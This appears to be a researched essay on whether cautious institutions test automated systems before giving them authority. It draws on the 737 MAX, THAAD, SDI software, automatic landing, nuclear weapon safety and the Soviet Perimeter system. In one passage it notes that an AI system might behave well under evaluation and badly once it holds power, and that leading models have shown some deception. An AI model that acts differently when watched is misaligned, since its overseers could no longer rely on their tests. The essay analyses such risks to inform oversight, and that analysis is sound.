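# Do cautious institutions verify automated systems before giving them authority?

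## The claim that cautious institutions check first

Machines already carry out decisions with large consequences. Autopilots fly airliners, software runs parts of nuclear power stations, trading programs buy and sell shares within milliseconds, and computers have handled parts of nuclear early warning and targeting for decades. In each case an institution chose to delegate, which means letting a system's output take effect without a person making the decision again, or with a person able only to veto it. Before delegating, an institution may or may not verify the system, which means gathering evidence that it will behave acceptably in the conditions where the institution will use it.

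As AI systems become able to do more of this work, people disagree about whether the institutions with most to lose will verify before they delegate. Many expect that they will. If so, a good deal of the worry about badly behaved AI in high places has an ordinary answer, which is that the bad system never gets the job. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. An institution that runs dangerous operations pays when they go wrong, so it wants to find a system's faults early.
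2. It has staff who can find those faults and procedures that make them look.
3. A system unfit for dangerous work will fail in tests, or in smaller jobs, before it reaches the dangerous one.
4. When that happens, the institution withholds the authority.

Each step is plausible on its own, but the conclusion that untrustworthy AI will not receive dangerous authority follows only if all of them hold in the same case.

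### Who argues it

The closest published version of this claim is in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They respond to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips pursues it so literally that it seizes the world's resources. They reply that nobody would have put such a system in charge, because long before it came near consequential decisions, it "would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts". They call this path to adoption "a fundamental feature of how organizations adopt technology". For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

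Much of their evidence is about how slowly institutions adopt new techniques. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk or child maltreatment, and found that most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, reports that general-purpose machine learning cannot yet meet the standard for safety-critical work, which suggests that such a standard exists. But slow adoption is weaker evidence of checking than it seems, because an organisation may be slow because it tests or because it has an old contract and a small budget. An old regression model can also go into service unchecked as easily as a new one.

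Driverless cars are better evidence for the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and find that the safer ones did better commercially. The cautious Waymo leads, Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four firms is a small sample, and it was still unclear when they wrote how much Tesla's aggressive approach would hurt it. But the comparison shows the mechanism the argument depends on, which is that careless firms suffered commercially for their carelessness.

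Much depends on this claim. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the same two writers say the speed of development matters less than others fear, because harm arises when people deploy AI and deployment leaves many chances to intervene. The AI Futures Project disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, mainly because it disagrees about the technology. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to overturn the two writers' estimates of what AI can do. That would leave institutions less time to check, but it doesn't settle whether they check when they do have time.

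Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. The military version of the claim comes from the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, judged machine learning too immature for nuclear operations and thought it unlikely that "risk-averse government bureaucracies will be at the forefront of adoption" there. In a later solo paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz asks why a military would fully automate early warning. His reasons for doubt are that modern militaries test their systems strictly, leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis, and "militaries want their systems to work". He reports that the difficulty of validating AI is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. The dangers of AI might even make nuclear planners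 more careful about where they use algorithms.

Horowitz argues that this depends on whether a state trusts its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. States that trust it have little reason to take risks with automation, while those that doubt it have more. The 2019 paper cites Perimeter, a Soviet system for semi-automatic nuclear retaliation, as a sign that some governments weigh the risks differently. Horowitz also says that the evidence to settle the question does not exist yet.

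One of his own examples points to a gap in the argument. At the start of the American Civil War, breech-loading and repeating rifles already worked well, but leading Union generals distrusted them and kept to muzzle-loaders, which probably hurt their army's performance. The generals were cautious but still misjudged the rifles. They relied on familiarity, and the same habit could lead an institution to accept a bad system once it became familiar.

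### Who disputes it

Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, is the main opponent of this claim on the military side. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, grants that militaries have strong institutional reasons to want robust equipment. But he thinks the fear of falling behind can override those reasons and produce a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each side skips tests to field its systems first.

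Scharre's best evidence is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter. The programme had planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift, but under schedule pressure it carried out only 33. In April 2000, vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could. Another example is the F-35 fighter, which went into production before its first test flight, even though the programme took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment. A military can be slow overall and still rush testing, so Scharre concludes that sluggish bureaucracy is "no defense against shoddy testing and premature fielding".

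These cases involve aircraft, and they show how the Pentagon treats a test plan under pressure. On AI, Scharre cites a 2019 RAND Corporation assessment, ordered by Congress, which found the Pentagon's test processes "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". That finding is old, and the Pentagon began building a new testing framework in 2021. But it counts against the assumption that a rich and careful institution must already have staff and procedures that can find the faults.

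The V-22 also casts doubt on the idea that suffering the consequences of failure is enough to make an institution check first. Four crashes during development killed 30 of the military's own people, and the programme continued. Scharre notes that accidents accounted for nearly a third of all US service members' deaths between 2006 and 2020. Armed forces accept some accidents as part of their work and weigh them against the value of having the weapon.

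Sullivan (2026) goes further in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, arguing that militaries often do not bear the consequences of failure at all. Sullivan teaches law at West Point and is replying directly to Narayanan and Kapoor. Taxpayers pay for weapons that fail, and civilians on the battlefield are harmed by errors in targeting. In a Ukrainian programme that lets foreign firms try out weapons at the front, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk. Sullivan also quotes the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued in January. It directs officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, has put test and evaluation on a list of barriers that "we are blowing up", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Such orders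 are good evidence of pressure to hurry but weaker evidence of what testers then did.

A more general form of the objection applies even if some institutions check carefully. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that firms which keep strict human oversight of their AI will lose ground to firms which cede control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They write that "those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." They argue from incentives and offer no case histories. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their model includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out how people resist, organise and change the rules. The careful firm won among the driverless-car companies, which is also a small counterexample.

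Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition erodes safety. They call such races extremely common in the history of industry, citing steamboats, mines and meatpacking, but argue that the races stopped once regulators made companies bear the costs. Scharre makes nearly the same observation about financial markets, where a regulator can impose circuit breakers (automatic halts in trading) on every competitor at once, but adds that nobody has that power over states. So for a bank or an airline, much of the dispute is about whether its regulator is effective. The dispute is harder to resolve for an army that fears a rival, because any restraint has to come from within its own country, despite pressure from abroad.

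### Reliability and trustworthiness

Saying that a system "passed its tests" can mean that it is reliable or that it is trustworthy. A reliable system works as specified, and a trustworthy one also acts acceptably in situations its specification doesn't cover.

In a hypothetical case, a harbour authority uses software to decide when ships may enter a narrow channel. The specification requires ships to stay at least 500 metres apart, and the software is reliable because it always keeps them that far apart. One night, a ship's crew radios that a sailor is badly injured. Because the channel is busy and the specification doesn't cover injuries, the software holds the ship at sea for six hours. A trustworthy system would have made room for the ship, or at least called a person.

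The paperclip argument is about trustworthiness, since it concerns a system that follows its instructions exactly and does something awful. Yet the proposed remedy is a record of "reliable performance" in smaller jobs. That works when the fault is crude, as with a robot that steals, but less well when the dangerous job has no smaller version. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train a missile-warning algorithm on simulated data, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks.

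Even plain reliability can be hard to establish. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on diagnoses that others had made. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that a system might behave well under evaluation and badly once it has power, and that leading models have already shown some deception. They regard this as an engineering problem. Perhaps it is, but until someone solves it, an AI system's good behavior in a minor role is weaker evidence of how it will behave in a major one than a pump's or a valve's would be.

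Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that military commanders should look beyond a model's reliability to how well it fits the team of people and machines around it. A model can meet its specification and still make the officers who use it worse at deciding.

### Gates, waivers and four questions

Evidence makes a difference only if someone has to act on it. A gate is a decision point that a system may pass only with specified evidence. A waiver is official permission to pass the gate without that evidence. A waiver need not be reckless, and it can at least leave a record of who accepted the risk. Without a gate, an institution can more easily abandon a plan to test quietly.

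Four questions pick out the places where the claim can fail in a particular case:

1. Did anyone gather evidence before delegation?
2. Did the evidence cover the real conditions of use?
3. Could a bad result have stopped the handover?
4. Did the authority stay within what the institution had checked?

Suppose the harbour authority ran the software beside its human controllers from April to September and compared their decisions. The harbour's fog comes in winter, so the trial missed it. The authority also dismissed its night controllers in June to save money, so by the end of the trial it could not have kept the old arrangement whatever the results were. The trial covered only cargo ships, but a year later a new director let the software clear passenger ferries as well, and nobody repeated the tests. An official could truthfully say that the harbour tested the system before relying on it,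 but the answers to the other three questions would all be no.

### Limits of the evidence

Any collection of well-documented cases overrepresents failures, because accidents prompt investigations. Army investigators studied the Patriot air-defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and regulators examined Knight Capital, a trading firm that its own faulty software crippled in 2012. Nobody investigates a system that its owners tested properly and that then ran for thirty years without trouble. There is no good way to estimate how large this bias is. The V-22 figures are public because the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, investigated the programme. Other programmes may have skipped as large a share of their tests and avoided accidents by luck.

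Military secrecy makes this worse, and it is not obvious whether it makes institutions look more or less cautious than they are. Sullivan stresses that classification keeps outsiders from the data they would need to evaluate an AI system, and that even insiders often lack the ground truth. They may never learn, for example, who was really in a targeted building. Secrecy can hide good tests as well as bad ones. If testers rejected a system before anyone outside had heard of it, that would be excellent evidence for the claim, but such cases are among the least likely to become public.

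One clear case of an institution that had the motive and the means to check a system, but didn't, is enough to refute the claim that cautious institutions always check. However many such cases we find, a sample like this can't show how often institutions fail to check.

Outcomes are also a poor guide to whether an institution checked a system first. Perimeter has never started a nuclear war, but that is consistent with its builders having tested it exhaustively or hardly at all. A bad outcome doesn't prove neglect either, since Epic validated its sepsis tool before hospitals found that it performed poorly.

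## What verification takes, and where it has been done

The most obvious evidence that a system is safe is a long run of trials without a failure. The strength of that evidence can be calculated, and it's usually weaker than the people relying on it think.

### What a clean record is worth

Let p be the chance that a system fails in any one trial. If p is the same every time and no trial affects another, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians discard any value of p that would have produced so good a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they have to keep is the one that solves

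(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. After 300 such operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out a death rate above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%. The approximation works for more than about 30 trials, and shorter runs require solving the equation exactly.

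Aviation authorities ask that critical equipment on airliners fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this rate still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. For equipment that runs continuously, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after t hours without failure is 3/t. Demonstrating the required rate directly therefore takes three billion hours without failure, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night. A single failure raises the total to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers repair the fault, they have a new program and must start counting hours again from zero.

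The second example has far fewer trials. THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) is an American system that destroys ballistic missiles by colliding with them late in their flight. Between 2007 and 2015 it hit 12 targets out of 12, and its maker, Lockheed Martin, advertised a "100% success rate", as the watchdog group POGO recounts in *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*. Solving (1 − p)¹² = 0.05 for the failure rate p gives 0.22, so the 12 hits support only the claim that THAAD succeeds more than about 78% of the time. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists 16 hits in 16 attempts, which raises the figure to 83%. To support a claim of 95% success, THAAD would need 59 hits in a row. In 2012 the agency was planning one test about every 18 months, and at one target per test the remaining 43 would take more than 60 years.

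THAAD could still be useful with a success rate of 78%, because a battery can fire two interceptors at each missile. If their misses were independent, both would miss only about 5% of the time. But if the first misses because of a decoy, the second will probably miss for the same reason.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resembled the war THAAD would fight. Mostly Missile Defense's *THAAD Flight and Intercept Tests Since 2005* (2016) lists what each test involved. By 2015, only three of the hits were against medium-range missiles (1,000 to 3,000 kilometres), and three hits out of three support a success rate above 37%. In April 2013 the Army sent THAAD to Guam to face North Korean missiles of still longer range, but THAAD was not tested against that class until July 2017. The official score also leaves out four tests in which the target malfunctioned before THAAD could fire. Excluding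 them is fair, since the interceptor had no chance to fail, but one of them would have been the first test against a more complex target that separates in flight.

POGO reports that the Pentagon's test office admitted in its 2024 report that it often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than for operational realism. In the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian attacks destroyed the radar of a THAAD battery in Jordan, putting the whole battery out of action. An intercept test doesn't measure that kind of failure. POGO is a critic of such weapons and relies on press reports. It has no wartime hit rate to compare with the tests, so we can't tell from the war whether the 78% was too low or too high.

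### Why more testing doesn't close the gap

Littlewood and Strigini also consider an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run. If it runs for some time without failing, say 1,000 hours, the assessor should give even odds that it will run for roughly that long again without failing. An assessor could instead start with some confidence, based on the design or the builders' reputation. But in one of their examples, an assessor who wants even odds of a million hours without failure and can test for only a thousand must more or less believe the program is that reliable before the test begins.

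A firm's good reputation doesn't justify that much confidence. If its last ten systems all met a very demanding target, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too.

Finding and repairing faults helps, but with diminishing returns, because testers find the most frequent faults first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which can undo all the earlier gains.

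NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

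They then examined the most popular way around the problem, having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. The system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If each version fails with probability p and the failures are independent, the system fails with probability of about 3p². If each version fails once in a million runs, the system would fail about three times in a trillion, and testers can come much closer to measuring the first rate than the second.

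Using several versions of a program makes a system much more reliable only if the versions fail independently, and experiments suggest that they do not. In the best known of these experiments, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that an input that is hard for one team is likely to be hard for the others. Testers also could not detect a weak tendency to fail together. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably never reveal it, although that rate is a hundred times too high for an airliner.

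Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but if a system acts only once a month, testers could run a lifetime of its inputs in 16 days, provided each case took a tenth of a second. Computers have since made this kind of testing much easier. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a short article written 20 years on, Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. Confidence in the results then depends on how far testers can trust the simulator and whatever they use to judge which answers are correct. Littlewood and Strigini still think their basic message holds, but deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on how dependable anyone can show a system to be.

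Mathematical proof is another way to gain confidence. In 2009 an Australian team proved the seL4 operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of code, correct against its specification. Littlewood and Strigini had thought in 1993 that no real problem was yet small and well understood enough for a proof to settle the matter, which is now out of date. But they also had a deeper objection, that a proof concerns a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. The harbour software described earlier could be proved to keep ships 500 metres apart and still leave the injured sailor waiting outside.

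One honest option for an institution that wants such a system anyway is to admit that it is relying on something other than a demonstrated failure rate. Aviation does roughly this for software. The one-in-a-billion target formally excluded software faults, and the industry's software standard prescribes good practices and documentation instead of a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini were scathing about this approach, and complained in 2011 that others were citing their argument to defend it. They also noted that nobody was collecting evidence of how well the prescribed practices work.

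The other option is to design the system so that the software doesn't have to be as reliable. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection than that had to get it from a separate mechanism.

 30,000 realistic demands without a failure are enough to support a claim of one in 10,000, and a patient tester can manage that.

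### A defence that nobody could rehearse

Testers can reproduce the conditions airliners fly in every day, but in 1985 the software engineer David Parnas argued that a proposed shield against nuclear missiles could never be tested realistically. President Reagan had called for the shield two years earlier, and the Pentagon office in charge of the project, the Strategic Defense Initiative, appointed Parnas to a panel on its computing. Parnas had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not object to weapons work in general. He resigned from the panel in June 1985 and gave his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

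Parnas argued that large programs become reliable mostly through use, as users run into faults and programmers repair them. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to make repairs, and left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. The missile shield's software would have no such period of correction, because the war would be too short for repairs. It would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day, using whatever satellites and communication links had survived. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded", though he did not claim to know that the software would fail.

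Some of his colleagues on the panel told the Los Angeles Times that he had judged an undeveloped idea too soon (*Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*). In a letter that July, John McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of AI research, accused the scientists who called reliable software impossible of "speaking beyond their competence" to support a political cause.

The panel itself gave the most substantial reply that December, in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It agreed that nobody could test the whole shield without a war, but said the same was true of the American nuclear arsenal. Planners trust the arsenal because its parts are largely independent. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, they can expect a similar rate across all missiles of that type, since one missile's malfunction doesn't usually cause another's. The panel therefore wanted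 a shield made of loosely connected groups of weapons, so that planners could learn about the whole by testing small parts. By its estimate, tight coordination improved performance by only about 20% in some cases, so the shield would lose little without it. The panel also proposed extensive simulation and continual tests of the deployed system against simulated attacks.

The panel was right that a different design would be easier to test than the enormous, tightly connected program Parnas had assumed, and this is a good answer to part of his argument. But loosely connected groups would probably still share software, so a decoy that fooled one could fool them all, much as a hard input causes programs written by separate teams to fail. An attacking missile's job is also easier to rehearse, because its target doesn't move.

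Simulation has a similar weakness, because it tests a system only against attacks that somebody thought of simulating. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* argued that simulated attacks would be realistic tests because a computer can't tell them from real ones, but that holds only for the kinds of attack that were simulated. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* gives two examples of what people leave out. In 2007, the computers on six F-22 fighters crashed when the planes first crossed the International Date Line, and the pilots had to follow their refuelling tankers back to Hawaii. The Patriot missile defence had intercepted six targets on the test range before the 1991 Gulf War, but Iraq's Scud missiles broke up and corkscrewed as they fell. By critics' analysis of video footage, Patriot missed at least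 28 times in 29 attempts. The Army disputed that analysis, but nobody disputes that the Scuds behaved unlike the test targets.

The United States never deployed Reagan's shield, so the dispute over its software remains unresolved. The much smaller homeland defence it fielded later has hit its target in 12 of 19 attempts. Parnas had no power to delay the programme, and resigning was the strongest action he could take.

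### Automatic landing

Civil aviation faced the same arithmetic when airlines wanted aircraft to land automatically in fog. British government engineers worked on automatic landing from the late 1940s. Around 1960 the Air Registration Board, then Britain's airworthiness authority, decided to require that automatic landing cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, which would make it roughly ten times as safe as landing by hand.

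Demonstrating this directly would take 30 million landings, so the engineers split the problem in two. They had to show that the aircraft would touch down in the right place when all its equipment worked, and that it would still land safely when some of the equipment broke.

Testers of automatic landing could learn much more from each touchdown than whether it succeeded, because they could measure where the wheels came down. Suppose that 100 landings scatter around the centre of the runway with a standard deviation of three metres. A landing 15 metres off would be five standard deviations out, and if the scatter follows a bell curve, fewer than one landing in a million will be that bad. Counting 100 successes alone would rule out only failure rates above 3%. But the lower estimate assumes that the bell curve holds far from the centre, where there are no measurements. Modern authorities therefore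 also require large numbers of simulated landings in varied winds, with real flights to check the simulator. Under American guidance, an airline new to the equipment is also expected to complete about 100 successful landings in ordinary service.

The engineers relied on design to guard against breakdowns. The Trident, the British airliner that pioneered the system, had three autopilot channels. If one channel's output differed from that of the other two, they overrode it and the landing continued. If each channel fails once in 1,000 hours and the critical part of the landing lasts 30 seconds, the chance that a given channel fails in that time is about eight in a million. By the 3p² formula, the chance of losing two is about two in ten billion. Testers can measure one channel's failure rate in a reasonable time and use it to calculate the chance of losing two.

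Butler and Finelli reject this calculation for software but accept it for hardware, because electrically separate boxes wear out independently. The calculation leaves out any mistake in the design that all three channels share, but the Trident's equipment was simple enough for engineers to look for such mistakes thoroughly.

Fog is also unusually easy to prepare for. An automatic landing system follows radio beams and measures its height by radio, and fog hardly affects either. A landing in clear weather, with pilots ready to take over, is therefore a fair test of a landing in fog. British European Airways made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in June 1965 but did not get permission to use the system in dense fog until the early 1970s. The regulator could take its time because airlines without permission diverted their flights to other airports, as they always had.

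### Nuclear weapons

The American nuclear weapons programme also set numerical limits that nobody could demonstrate by trial. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its hydrogen bombs went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. By a later Sandia engineer's account, a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Further accidents in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy matters, set out criteria for new weapons:

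- In normal conditions, the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident such as a fire or a crash, it must be below one in a million.
- If the conventional explosive inside goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be below one in a million.

Engineers can't check the second criterion by direct testing, because they would have to burn three million hydrogen bombs. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, instead looked for a design that would make the claim easier to establish. They enclosed the parts that set off the weapon behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The only way through is a switch called a strong link, which closes only when it receives a particular sequence of 24 pulses that an accident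 is extremely unlikely to produce. They also put a weak link inside the barrier, a component that the weapon needs to detonate. In a fire, heat should destroy the weak link while the strong link is still holding.

This replaces a question about a million accidents with one that a laboratory can test in an oven, which is which of two components fails first as the temperature rises. The test works because engineers can measure the temperature and raise it well above the point that destroys the weak link. If the switch survives that, it should survive the temperatures in between. Littlewood and Strigini note that this reasoning usually doesn't hold for software, because a program that handles one input correctly can still fail on a very similar one.

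Several organisations could object to a new weapon. The laboratories had to certify their designs, a Pentagon review group compared each design with the military's stated requirements before the services accepted it, and separate safety studies governed how the services could handle it. These strict criteria constrained new weapons but had little effect on those the Air Force already depended on. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president at Sandia, warned the government in a letter that many bombs in service had been built for long storage and short journeys, while the Air Force was keeping them on bombers ready to take off. He wanted the worst of them modified or retired. The Air Force resisted the expense, and some of the weapons that worried Sandia stayed on alert aircraft until 1990.

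### The 737 MAX

American aviation had most of these advantages when Boeing developed the 737 MAX in the 2010s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had numerical targets and the legal power to refuse approval, and it required manufacturers to analyse how their systems could fail. It demanded more evidence for systems whose failure would be more serious. A "catastrophic" failure has to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours and no single fault may cause it, while for a "major" failure one in 100,000 hours is enough. So if a manufacturer puts a system in too mild a category, the system does not get the strictest checks.

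The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the early design, MCAS acted only when two kinds of sensor both indicated such a manoeuvre, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing judged that a malfunction in normal flight would be "major", assuming that pilots would recognise it and react within a few seconds. According to congressional investigators, Boeing had reason to doubt this assumption, because one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had called the result catastrophic.

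In 2016, flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to deal with that. The new version could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. It no longer needed two kinds of sensor to agree. Either of the two vanes on the sides of the nose, which measure the angle of the oncoming air, could now set it off alone. Boeing decided that the change added no serious risk and did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment.

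The FAA was poorly placed to notice. Under a long-standing arrangement, Boeing employees did much of the review on the agency's behalf. An international panel of regulators found in 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA training officials about how far MCAS had been expanded.

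On 29 October 2018, a faulty vane on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS soon after take-off from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Within weeks, FAA analysts estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, MCAS brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in much the same way, and another 157 people died. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed two days later.

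## Perimeter and the Soviet proposal for automatic launch

Boeing gave MCAS more authority than its regulator had checked. In the 1980s, Soviet missile designers offered their commanders a system with far more authority than MCAS, which would have ordered nuclear retaliation by itself if an American attack had killed everyone entitled to give the order. The commanders probably refused it, but historians still disagree, partly because people confuse the proposed system with Perimeter, a related one that the Soviet Union built and Russia inherited.

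### The fear of decapitation

The problem grew out of a fairly cautious recommendation. In the late 1960s, a government commission advised the Soviet Union to plan to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. The commission considered and rejected launching as soon as radars reported incoming missiles. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives two reasons. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, and radars on Soviet territory would have detected an attack too late to leave the leaders much time.

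Under this plan, a false alarm could not start a war on its own. But somebody had to survive the attack and still be able to communicate with the missile forces. Soviet command was so centralised that a "decapitating strike" on Moscow might have left hundreds of working missiles with nobody authorised to fire them.

*Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) collected interviews with retired Soviet officials, several of whom had worried for years about whether Soviet missiles could be launched after an American attack. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the missile forces' science and technology committee, once calculated that only two of every 100 silos that survived an all-out attack would be able to launch, because the command system was so fragile. Two research institutes had put the figure at 6% and 10%. Kalashnikov also said that a single military cable linked Moscow with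 the Far East. Such doubts gave the Soviet Union a strong motive to automate, according to Horowitz's reasoning about second-strike capability.

### How Perimeter works

Perimeter is a way of sending launch orders after ordinary communications have failed. Podvig's paper and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that he edited, describe roughly the following steps:

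1. The leadership issues a preliminary command. In peacetime the network physically cannot carry a launch order, and this command connects it. It can also authorise a reserve command post to act if the leadership is lost.
2. Detectors that register ground shock and other effects confirm that nuclear weapons have exploded on national territory.
3. The reserve post establishes that it has lost contact with the leadership and with the General Staff's central command post.
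4. Officers at the reserve post decide whether to launch.
5. If they do, command rockets take off from heavily protected silos. They carry radio transmitters and broadcast launch orders and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
6. Missiles in their silos receive the signal and launch, if necessary without any action by the local crews.

The preliminary command is not an order to fire, so the leaders could issue it in response to a warning and then wait. Podvig thinks the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would all have had to take part.

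The sixth step is full delegation, because a radio signal replaces the officers at every silo. In the fourth step, people still judge whether the country is under attack, but Podvig says outsiders don't know how much freedom these people would have had. If their orders were to fire whenever the first three conditions held, their decision might have been little more than a formality.

The United States had a similar arrangement, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, in which missiles carried radio equipment to broadcast launch orders. A person had to press a button to launch these missiles.

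### The Dead Hand

The "Dead Hand" was a proposal to remove the fourth step. The name covers at least two designs. The 2001 chapter describes a version in which the leadership would activate Perimeter early in a crisis, and the command rockets would take off automatically if no order to stop arrived within a set time. Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic weapons, described a different version to Hines, in which each command rocket had its own sensors. Once somebody in Moscow had unblocked the system, the sensors would launch the rocket when they detected the light, ground shock, radiation or air pressure of a nuclear attack.

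A person had to switch on either version of the Dead Hand. After that, it would have run in automatic mode, acting unless a person stopped it. Perimeter with a crew runs in semi-automatic mode, acting only if a person approves. The difference matters most when the leadership goes silent. Silence from Moscow allows the officers at Perimeter's reserve post to consider launching, whereas it would have been enough to cause a launch in the timer version of the Dead Hand.

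A serious argument for the automatic mode was that it would let leaders wait to find out whether a warning was real. Leaders who hear that missiles are on the way, and expect to die within minutes, have a strong reason to fire at once. That reason would be weaker if a machine were certain to retaliate for them. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported American missiles that did not exist, and a leader with a Dead Hand might have felt less pressure to act on such a report.

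But the argument depends on being able to stop the machine. According to the 2001 chapter, Soviet officials regarded the automatic mode as potentially dangerous because nobody might be able to stop the process once it had begun. The designers wanted the machine because they expected communications to fail in a war, but the same failure could have blocked the order to stop it. With the timer version, a broken link during a false alarm might have been indistinguishable from the death of the leadership.

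### The witnesses

Most of the evidence about whether the Soviet Union ever installed the automatic trigger comes from a few retired officials. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon, printed the records of Hines's interviews. The main accounts are these:

| Who | When | What he said about the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's military-industry department | 1985, in an internal memo | Officials were neglecting a proposal for fully automatic retaliation |
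| Varfolomei Korobushin, former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | 10 December 1992 | It was in place, but switched off except in a crisis |
| Andrian Danilevich, former General Staff adviser on strategy | 14 December 1992 | The General Staff knew of the idea, which was rejected as too dangerous |
| Vitalii Kataev, former Central Committee adviser | June 1993 | It existed alongside a trigger under central control |
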